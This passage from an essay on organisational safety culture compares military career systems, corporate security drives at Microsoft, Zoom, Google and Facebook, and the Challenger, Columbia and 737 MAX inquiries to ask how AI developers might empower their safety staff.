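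The founders had much less success in changing the Army's career system. They wanted some jobs to go to the most skilled person regardless of rank, and they wanted specialists to be able to write code for 25 years if they liked. The Army largely kept its usual system, under which officers who miss promotion may have to leave. A central board decides promotions, and it may include nobody from the candidate's branch. Skilled officers who do well have to move from technical work into command. Lonergan and Snyder report that the Army struggles to find leaders who understand the work and to keep its specialists.

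There is also a case for the Army's system. Lonergan and Snyder quote one person who warned that leaders who had risen through technical work alone would be less steeped in the Army and less respected by the rest of it.

Much of the evidence about careers comes from the founders, who preferred their own plans to the ones the Army adopted. Their accounts are good evidence of what they asked for, but weaker evidence of why the Army refused. The branch was also only 11 years old when the study appeared, whereas Moffett's bureau was 18 years old when Towers became its chief.

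### Safety staff as a minor branch

Safety staff at an AI developer resemble a minor military branch if nobody can reach the top through safety work. A safety researcher who wants to run a division may have to move into product management, just as a cyber officer has to move into command. Even a moderate disadvantage at each level then compounds, making safety staff much less likely to reach the top.

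A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom do safety work. There are three promotions between the bottom and the top. At each level, the company promotes only 10% of its safety staff but 20% of its other staff.

| Level | Safety staff | Other staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one promotion | 10 | 180 | 5.3% |
| After two | 1 | 36 | 2.7% |
| After three | 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.4% |

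The shares depend only on the ratio between the two promotion rates, so 40% and 20% would give the same shares. If large companies with these rates filled ten top posts at random from the people who had risen that far, about one company in eight would have at least one person from safety in those posts, compared with about two in three if the rates were equal.

Slower promotion need not come from prejudice, since a safety team might need fewer managers. The calculation also assumes that everyone starts at the bottom, which is roughly true of armed services. *Promotion*, a chapter on diversity among American military leaders, likewise describes a closed personnel system, in which groups that advance more slowly end up underrepresented at the top. Companies can hire from outside, though, and giving one of the ten posts to a head of safety would immediately raise the share from 1.4% to 10%.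 The 1926 law similarly reserved posts for naval aviators.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike an American naval officer, who cannot take his rank to another country's navy, a safety researcher can leave for a rival within a month. The company may listen to her more carefully because it knows this, but if she does leave, it loses someone who might have risen to a senior post. A company can also hire an experienced head of safety within months, while the Navy waited decades for Towers. OpenAI was founded only in 2015, so no AI developer could have followed the Navy's timetable. However, an outside hire may lack the respect of colleagues, which Rosen thought essential.

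A military service can also go for decades without learning whether its doctrine works, whereas an AI company sees its sales figures every day and can quickly reward the people who build the product. The dangers that safety staff study may take years to appear, or never appear. Fighter pilots gained influence when a war gave them a chance to prove their worth. Safety staff might gain influence in the same way after a serious accident, even though their job is to prevent accidents.

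Civilian officials have less power over the leaders of AI companies than over military leaders. Congress could decide who commanded the Navy's carriers, and McNamara could enlarge the fighter force whatever the bomber generals preferred. No civilian ministry commands an AI company. Governments can regulate it and might require it to appoint someone responsible for safety, but they do not normally choose its executives. Its board of directors can, so the board is the closest equivalent to a ministry. But a founder or a few investors may control the board, and they may want what the executives want. Posen's account, in which alarmed politicians force a dominant branch to change, therefore applies only weakly to AI companies.

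The biggest difference is in the work itself. Moffett could promise the admirals a stronger fleet. Safety staff can sometimes make a similar offer, such as a model that business customers trust, but part of their job is to restrain the company's main activity. They may have to argue that the company should release a model later or not at all. If managers earn promotion through successful launches, they will find it hard to reward someone for preventing one. Safety staff could copy the Army's cyber officers and present their work as product development. That might gain them status, but it would also give them a reason to neglect the work of delaying or opposing releases.

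### Military findings that survive

The Army's experience with its cyber branch still applies to AI companies, because it concerns how an organisation decides whom to promote. The Army gave cyber officers combat status but still judged them largely as general-purpose leaders. A company could likewise praise its safety staff in public but promote people for launching products. Its promotion decisions would be better evidence of what it valued than its speeches or job titles.

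Reserving posts can also work in a company, and much sooner than equal promotion would, but the effect depends on who qualifies. The 1926 law accepted observers as well as pilots, which helped aviation by bringing in officers with rank and connections. A company might appoint a respected product manager as head of safety after six months of safety work. Colleagues would probably listen to him, but if he expected to return to product work, his career would still depend on the people whose plans he had to question.

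The Polaris model suits safety work that consists of building something, such as tools for monitoring an AI system in use. A team with its own money can work on these for years without losing its engineers to the next product launch. The Polaris model is less helpful for stopping a product launch. Raborn controlled his own missile but had no power over the Navy's other ships and weapons. A safety unit that controls its own budget but has no authority over other teams' projects could likewise have no say in what the company releases.

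Worden's warning about narrow leadership also applies to safety staff. People who have spent their careers on one danger may overrate it or overlook another. Worden recommended that senior leaders come from a mixture of backgrounds, which supports including safety staff in a company's decisions but not putting them in charge of every decision.

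## When technology firms put another priority ahead of their core product

The US Navy took decades to promote aviators to its top posts, but the head of a technology company can move thousands of engineers to new work within weeks. Some companies have done this for security, and others for a commercial aim. Those that did it for security had to overcome the advantages of a core product, which normally has results that are easier to measure and customers who are already paying.

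### Why the core product usually wins

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if the measure is accurate and employees respond strongly to money.

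In a simple case, an engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between building features and testing for dangers. Her company can count the features but cannot tell how carefully she tests, and an untested product is worthless to it. On a fixed wage, she will split her time as her manager asks, perhaps 30 hours on features and 10 on testing. If the company then adds a bonus of even one dollar for each hour's worth of features, every hour of testing costs her a dollar in lost bonus, so she stops testing and the product becomes worthless.

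This result is extreme because the engineer has no reason of her own to test. In a milder version of the model, she does some testing because she cares about it, but does less as she spends more time on features. Suppose an extra hour on features is worth $100 to the company and an extra hour of testing $150. If the company measures features without error, the best bonus for an hour's worth of features is $100 minus $150 times the hours of testing she gives up for it.

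| Testing given up for each extra hour on features | Best bonus per hour's worth of features |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| 15 minutes | $62.50 |
| 30 minutes | $25 |
| 48 minutes | –$20 |

In the last row, the company gains $100 of features and loses $120 of testing, so any bonus for features would do harm. If the measure is also unreliable and the engineer dislikes risk, the positive bonuses should be even smaller.

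A company can also protect the unmeasured task by restricting the work that competes with it, or by giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a company should put easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. This supports separate safety teams, but only as far as the work can be separated. A safety team can run its own tests, but it still depends on feature engineers to write careful code and fix the problems it finds.

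The paper cites fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. The theory explains this well, since a manager on commission might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that someone else owns. But the example does not show how strongly engineers respond to bonuses for features.

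Existing customers also give the core product an advantage. In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied computer disk drive makers. Leading firms developed even difficult new technologies when their customers wanted them, but failed with simpler ones that at first suited only new markets, because they gave money and staff to projects for powerful customers. Seagate, for example, had working prototypes of a smaller drive in 1985 but shelved them after its main customers, desktop computer makers, showed little interest.

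Christensen later developed a much broader theory of how simple products displace established companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* questioned that theory using a survey of experts on 77 of its standard examples, only seven of which fitted all of its main elements. This criticism is less damaging to the narrower finding about how firms divide their resources. If that finding holds for safety, a company will pay more readily for protection that its large customers request than for protecting people who buy nothing from it.

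### Microsoft stops work on Windows

By the end of 2001, weak security was becoming a business problem for Microsoft. Viruses had spread through its software, and a newly discovered flaw led the FBI to issue a rare warning to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Businesses were considering security when they chose software. A panel of experts had also suggested that lawmakers consider ending software companies' special protection from product liability lawsuits.

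On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed all full-time staff a memo about what he called Trustworthy Computing, which The Register printed in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. His reason was commercial. Features would not matter unless customers trusted the software, and Microsoft was about to ask them to rely on .NET, its new platform for online services. He was therefore asking staff to delay the current product partly to help sell .NET.

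Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Gates's order as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance because it came from the top. Microsoft had employed a team of security specialists since well before 2002, but that had not been enough to stop work on Windows. Lipner and Howard (2005), two Microsoft security engineers, wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the reviews that followed the order would have been much harder without top management's active support.

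Gates described the halt in an email to customers that July, which a reader reposted on the mailing list KCLUG (2002). More than 8,500 engineers stopped their development work while the company searched millions of lines of Windows code for security flaws. Managers had expected the work to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, or about $12,000 for each engineer. Thurrott (2002) put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, possibly because he counted the whole delay to three Windows releases.

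The halt restricted the work that competed with security. While nobody was building features, engineers gave up nothing by looking for flaws, so Microsoft did not first have to find a way to reward security. Doing so would have been difficult because it is hard to tell whether one program is more secure than another, as Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out the same month.

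Microsoft later used its security bulletins, the notices it issued when it fixed flaws in software already on sale, as a rough measure. Microsoft published these counts in 2004:

| Software | Bulletins without the new process | Bulletins with it | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server (critical or important bulletins only) | 40 (Windows 2000) | 9 (Windows Server 2003) | First 320 days on sale |
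| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months |

Critics objected that Microsoft had rated bulletins on a different scale when Windows 2000 came out. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the old bulletins by the new rules. However, Microsoft was still rating its own products, and a bulletin records only a flaw that somebody has found. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* later gave figures of 62 and 24 for the two Windows versions, which is a smaller proportional drop. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to conclude that the process worked. But three products improved by a wide margin, so the reviews probably made some difference.

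These gains took time to appear, and a manager who judged the halt after six months might have called it a failure. By mid-September 2002, months after the halt, Thurrott had counted 48 bulletins for the year and expected the total to pass the previous year's record of 60. Many concerned software that Microsoft had written long before the halt.

Microsoft then made the temporary effort a permanent process. Each product team got an adviser from the central security team at the planning stage, and engineers took security training every year. The central team did a Final Security Review two to six months before a product was finished. This review was compulsory for most software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to the internet. The team used the review to tell top management how well the product was likely to withstand attack, but Lipner and Howard stressed that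 the result was not simply pass or fail. The security team could therefore insist on being heard, but it did not have an independent safety authority's power to stop a project.

Customers stayed with Microsoft while its security was poor. In Computerworld, the security writer David Rice wrote that, as Gates was leaving, the company had about half the server market and more than 90% of the desktop market, and that neglecting security had done it no apparent harm. If he was right, Microsoft acted more because it feared losing customers than because it was losing them.

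### Zoom's 90-day freeze

The video-meeting service Zoom had about 10 million daily meeting participants at the end of 2019 and more than 200 million by March 2020, as the pandemic sent people home. Strangers broke into meetings to harass people or show explicit material, and the company admitted it had wrongly suggested that its calls were end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the participants could access them. TechCentral reported that founder and chief executive Eric Yuan apologised and stopped all new feature development for 90 days so engineers could work on security.

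The rocket company SpaceX banned Zoom on 28 March, four days before the freeze began. Within days of Yuan's announcement, New York City's schools told staff to move to other services such as Microsoft Teams (Fortune, 2020). *Zoom backlash intensifies as companies from Daimler to BofA institute bans* (Wu, Savov and Nguyen, 2020) reported later in April that Daimler, Ericsson and Bank of America were among the companies discouraging or restricting the use of Zoom. Most of these customers acted after Yuan had announced the freeze, so they cannot have caused it, but they gave him reason to see it through.

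Yuan made seven public commitments, and Zoom (2020) hired Facebook's former chief security officer, Alex Stamos, as an outside adviser. After the 90 days, CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards* carried the company's own report that it had released more than 100 features related to privacy, safety or security. These included stronger encryption, and meeting passwords and waiting rooms turned on by default. Zoom had also paid three firms to test its defences and formed a council of 36 security chiefs from other organisations. A promised report on requests for users' data was not ready, as TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone* pointed out.

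Almost all of Zoom's figures measure how much work it did, not how many fewer intruders got into meetings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NYC schools lift ban on Zoom* (2020) gives better evidence that the changes satisfied a demanding customer, since New York's schools returned to Zoom in May. Intruders were still disrupting school events elsewhere, however. Zoom did not publish what the freeze cost, and none of its seven commitments changed how it paid its staff.

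Zoom's engineers could also keep doing familiar work, because improving security meant building different parts of the core product, including features users could see, such as waiting rooms. A company would find it harder to spend 90 days on dangers that its customers never notice.

The encryption problem existed long before the freeze. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. Zoom settled the case in November 2020 and said it had already fixed the problems (Fortune, 2020). The FTC did not claim that hackers had exploited the weaknesses. Zoom had kept developing features for about four years despite the false security claim, which became urgent when millions of new users and journalists started paying attention.

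### Microsoft returns to the problem

Microsoft's security drive lost prominence after a decade. In 2014 the company moved its Trustworthy Computing group into its cloud and enterprise division. Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) presents the move as a way to continue the work, and the group kept its company-wide programmes.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, that its security culture was inadequate, and that the company had drifted from the principles of Gates's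 2002 memo. The board suggested that managers consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

Microsoft accepted responsibility for the failings the board listed. It had already announced a Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, which it expanded in May 2024. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had. This time the company also changed its pay rules. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses. All employees would also have to discuss their contribution to security in performance reviews.

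Microsoft reported in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative, four times as many as in 2002. It had also appointed 13 deputy security chiefs across its divisions. But it did not call a general halt to feature work or set an end date for the initiative. In April 2025 it reported that five of the initiative's 28 objectives were close to completion.

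The new pay rule has limited force because bonuses are a small part of what top executives earn. Nadella asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, which roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares, and an executive paid in shares still has a strong interest in sales growth. The rule may matter more to the managers below, who can see from it what their superiors will ask about.

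The initiative's effect on security is also hard to judge. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after an initial fix proved incomplete. The flaws were in the version that customers run on their own computers, whereas the initiative had concentrated on the cloud. Neither the number of engineers nor a single attack can show whether such failures have become rarer.

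### Google's social network and its search results

Google tied pay much more strongly to a commercial aim. Facebook was growing quickly when Larry Page became Google's chief executive in April 2011. According to a memo that Business Insider published that month, Page made every employee's bonus depend partly on how well the company brought social features into its products. Bonuses could rise or fall by 25% depending on the result. Even an engineer working on maps or email therefore had a financial reason to help a product that brought in no revenue.

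Google launched its social network, Google+, that June and connected it to its other services. From 2013, people needed a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. Many users hated this rule, and Google dropped it in 2015. The bonus rewarded integration, which managers could observe, but it could not make people want to use the network. In 2018, Google disclosed that 90% of visits to the consumer version lasted less than five seconds.

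In October 2018, Google disclosed that a flaw in Google+, which it had found and fixed seven months earlier, had exposed private profile data from up to 500,000 accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's lawyers had warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google replied that it had found no sign of misuse and that the case had not met its criteria for notifying users. It closed the consumer version of Google+ in 2019.

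Emails from early 2019, made public as exhibits in the US Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly, show a conflict within the company over its core product. Search revenue was falling behind its target, and managers declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm that gives a problem priority over normal work. Ben Gomes, who ran search, worried that his team was becoming too involved in making money. He noted that he could easily increase the number of searches in ways that would harm users, such as turning off spelling correction, because people who get poor results search again.

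Gomes's example closely matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. Google could count searches every day, but the quality of its results was harder to measure. That spring an advertising executive, Jerry Dischler, asked colleagues to consider product changes that would help the company reach its quarterly target. He warned that otherwise sales staff would miss their quotas and investors would punish the company.

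In *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), Ed Zitron argued from these emails that Google had weakened its search results to increase revenue. He also noted that Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, replaced Gomes the year after they were written. Google called the claim about its results baseless speculation. It said that its March 2019 update was meant to improve quality and that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results. The emails are good evidence that advertising managers pressured the search team and that Gomes resisted. They do not establish that the results got worse, which would require comparing results from before and after.

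### Facebook's integrity and growth teams

Facebook's integrity teams tried to reduce false, hateful and violent material, while its growth teams tried to get people to use the service more. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", after noticing that users were commenting and posting less. The Wall Street Journal's *The Facebook Files* (2021), which drew on documents Frances Haugen took from the company, reported that a like was worth one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment up to 30. Facebook's researchers warned that angry and divisive posts did well under this system.

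Facebook's integrity staff proposed removing the part of the formula that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 the company made this change for posts about health and civic matters. But Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not want to extend it to other subjects if that would substantially reduce the interaction score, according to an internal account of a meeting with him.

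The New York Times described a similar case in November 2020. Facebook had trained a system to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and to show them less often. This worked in a test, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version that did not have this effect. In both cases, integrity staff influenced the company's decisions until their changes began to reduce a measure of use.

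Facebook disputed the conclusion that it put growth before safety. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that promoting angry posts for profit made no sense because advertisers do not want to appear beside them. He added that Facebook had introduced the 2018 ranking change knowing that people would spend less time on the service. Showing fewer viral videos in late 2017 had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company also said that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent $13 billion on these areas since 2016.

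The loss of 50 million hours is the strongest part of this reply, because it shows that Facebook did not always put usage first. But Zuckerberg had told investors that the shift would strengthen the business in the long run, so it was not purely a sacrifice. The staff and spending figures show that Facebook did a lot of safety work, but not how often that work changed a decision. In the documented cases, the integrity teams' proposals had to pass a test of how they affected usage.

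### What the cases have in common

| Case | Trigger | Who gave the order | Time limit | Measure or pay rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Viruses and worried business customers | Chairman | 30 days planned, nearly 60 taken | Security bulletins, used later | Fewer serious bulletins, by its own count |
| Zoom, 2020 | Intruders and a false claim about encryption | Chief executive | 90 days | Seven public commitments | Many new protections, one report late |
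| Microsoft, 2024 | Foreign intrusion and an official report | Chief executive | None | Part of senior bonuses | Work continuing, effect unclear |
| Google+, 2011 | Facebook's growth | Chief executive | None; the bonus rule covered one year | All bonuses, up or down 25% | Consumer network closed in 2019 |
| Google search, 2019 | Revenue below target | Managers in search and advertising | End of the quarter | Searches and revenue | Effect on results disputed |
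| Facebook, 2018–2020 | Less commenting and posting | Chief executive | None | Interaction score | Some integrity changes limited |

In all three security cases, the company faced a crisis visible to outsiders, and the order came from the top. But Page's order also came from the top in response to a threat, and he backed it with more money than either Microsoft initiative offered its staff. These conditions help explain how a company moves its staff away from their usual work, but not why it chooses security as the new priority.

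How much pressure customers could put on each company may explain more. Companies and schools could replace Zoom within weeks, and Microsoft's business customers could at least postpone their next purchase. Facebook's users did not pay for the service and would have had to leave their friends behind, while its advertisers could not easily see how it ranked posts. This fits Christensen and Bower's finding that companies direct resources to what their powerful customers want. It suggests that AI developers will respond faster to dangers that affect paying customers, such as stolen data, than to those that mainly affect other people.

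A measure seems to help by giving managers something to ask about after the crisis has passed, but staff may then try to improve the measure rather than what it is meant to track. A time limit seems to make a freeze on feature work easier to accept, because managers know when it will end. Feature work then regains its old advantages unless the company has made a permanent change, as Microsoft did with its compulsory reviews. Even those reviews did not prevent the decline that the review board described two decades later.

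### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

These six cases, like the well-known military ones, are too few and too unusual to show how often safety is put ahead of a core product when the two conflict. Suppose technology companies face 1,000 such conflicts and choose safety in 300 of them. If journalists report one in 100 of those decisions and one in 20 of the other 700, the public will hear of three cases where companies chose safety and 35 where they didn't. Companies will seem to choose safety 8% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If journalists were instead more likely to report the decisions that favoured safety, the public would overestimate how often companies make them.

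The evidence about the two groups of cases also comes from different sources. Microsoft and Zoom themselves announced their security drives and chose which results to publish. Much of what is known about Google and Facebook comes from leaks and a lawsuit, which tend to reveal what a company would rather keep private. Microsoft in 2002 may have had arguments as bitter as those at Facebook, and Facebook may have delayed many products for safety reasons, without the public hearing about either.

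A fair estimate needs a complete list of decisions. Microsoft's Final Security Reviews could have supplied one, because every product covered by the rules had to go through a review whether or not anything was wrong. A researcher with access to those files could count how often reviews delayed or changed a product, and check whether this happened less often for products that earned more.

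## What accident investigations found about safety staff and management

A public inquiry into a major accident can obtain internal files that researchers studying technology companies rarely see. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, collected about 122,000 pages of documents and questioned managers and engineers under oath. Investigators can use such records to trace a warning from one person to the next, sometimes almost hour by hour.

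Inquiry members already know which of the many warnings was correct, so that warning looks more obvious to them than it did before the accident. They seldom study occasions when managers overruled a similar warning and nothing went wrong, so inquiries, like the military and corporate cases, cannot show how often safety advice succeeds. Witnesses who fear blame or lawsuits also have reason to remember their own conduct favourably, so documents they wrote before the accident are usually better evidence than their later accounts.

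### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A pair of rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, including Robert Ebeling and Roger Boisjoly, learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (–3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past them badly. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised Marshall in a teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.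 His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff had found themselves trying, without success, to prove that the booster would fail.

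Those who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument. Mulloy thought it had been settled at his level and did not mention it to the manager of the shuttle programme or to NASA's head of space flight. The decision-makers also did not know that O-ring damage in 1985 had led to a formal launch constraint, which Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider.

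The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, noticed that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference held the night before the launch, and none sat on the team that managed the countdown. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director whose engineers developed the hardware. NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth.

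An invitation might not have been enough, because a safety officer who relied on Marshall's safety records might have supported the launch. Marshall's safety staff had failed to notice that damage to these O-rings, found on only one of the first nine flights, had affected more than half of the flights since. Their problem reports also wrongly listed the joint as having a backup seal. In 1983, a safety director at the Johnson Space Center had submitted the change that ended the requirement for project offices to report flight safety problems to the programme manager.

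NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. It also moved quality staff at two centres out of the engineering departments and expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988. Employees could now report a hazard to an independent agent if the normal channels failed. The commission had wanted a new safety panel to report to the shuttle's manager, but NASA placed it under the safety office to make it more independent, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

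### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years studying the same records. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which a group repeatedly accepts small departures from what it expected until they seem normal.

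The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They then treated similar damage as within their experience. When worse damage occurred, they did another analysis and widened the limit. Before one flight in 1985, for example, engineers predicted that gas would erode the main O-ring in another booster joint by at most 0.070 inches, but it eroded 0.171 inches. Managers were reassured by a leak test at higher pressure, although the commission later thought this test had probably caused much of the damage by blowing holes in the protective putty.

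In Vaughan's account, the engineers lost the argument partly because everyone on the call accepted NASA's demand for numbers. Boisjoly's case was weak by the usual standards of such meetings. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness", and someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F.

The commission found that four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, as had all three colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three of the coldest launches would be among the seven with damage would have been only about 2%. Engineers could have calculated this before Challenger's launch, but they mainly compared the flights that had damage. Safety staff with time to examine the whole record could have given Boisjoly the numbers he needed.

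If Vaughan is right, the absence of safety staff mattered less, since staff who shared the group's assumptions would have been little help. But not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly had written six months earlier that a failure of the joint could cost lives. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued for a delay even after his company had reversed its advice against launching. Normalisation may explain why managers found the engineers' case unconvincing, but not why they kept the disagreement from their superiors.

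### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of foam insulation had fallen from the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle's designers had considered foam loss dangerous. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) explains that parts of the heat shield were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. But after many flights had returned safely with foam damage, managers had come to treat such damage as something to repair between flights.

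Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after the launch, and some tried three times to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, ended the effort after she found no one with a formal requirement for the pictures. Without them, the engineers couldn't show that the damage was serious. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 17 years earlier.

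Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that they were passive and gave worried engineers no way to be heard. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board wrote that this did not reflect reality, and that safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision.

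The board also blamed budget and schedule pressure. One of its members, John Logsdon, told PBS that the shuttle's budget and workforce had each fallen by 40% during the 1990s. NASA had set a date in February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station, and distributed a screen saver that counted down to it in seconds, according to SpaceRef. A formal finding that foam was dangerous could have delayed that launch. The deadline could have influenced managers even if they never weighed the crew's safety against it, because a tight schedule also affects which questions people think they have time to investigate.

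The board made 29 recommendations, including an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy both managed the boosters and waived the constraint on launching them. Under the board's proposal, he would have had to get that waiver from someone whose career did not depend on the launch date. The board also wanted safety staff to have independent funding.

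The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident, despite the reorganisation that followed it. The board's agreement with Vaughan doesn't independently support her theory, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes.

NASA gave its chief engineer much of the authority that the board had proposed. In June 2006, he and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. The objections did not change the decision, but Griffin knew about them when he made it, unlike the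 officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986 without knowing that engineers had objected.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that a similar system worked well in a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences.

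The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft, lets Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These "authorized representatives" are an example of embedded safety, since Boeing pays them to represent the FAA's interests inside the company. In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published a report on how this arrangement had worked, based on about 600,000 pages of records.

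According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and Boeing kept its single-sensor design. The company also had a financial reason to present the system as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the new one.

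Many people made small decisions over several years, rather than in one meeting like the Challenger teleconference, and few of them knew everything about the system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure, which suggests that some also had reason to keep quiet. Defenders of the arrangement could cite a committee appointed by the transportation secretary, which concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and made fundamental changes.

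In 2019, Boeing had its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of to the managers of individual aircraft programmes. It also created a central safety organisation and a safety committee on its board. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules on authorized representatives and ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. It also found that many employees did not understand how the company's new safety procedures applied to them. Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against the FAA's representatives, but managers could still affect the representatives' pay and chances of being furloughed. Boeing agreed that it had more work to do. The panel was not investigating a particular accident and had begun its work before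 a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, so hindsight is less of a problem than in the other inquiries. However, interviews cannot show how much the weaknesses raised the risk of a crash.

### Separate or embedded safety staff

AI developers also have to decide where safety staff belong. OpenAI has merged safety work with research, and xAI has argued against having safety departments.

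Embedded staff can spot a danger while it is still easy to fix. In all three cases, the people who first recognised the problem were close to the technical work: Thiokol's engineers, the engineers who studied the foam strike, and Boeing's test pilot. Staff in a separate unit may know too little about that work. The commission found that Johnson's large safety staff lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware and did not receive Marshall's monthly problem reports. An outside advisory panel had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971, but the commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint.

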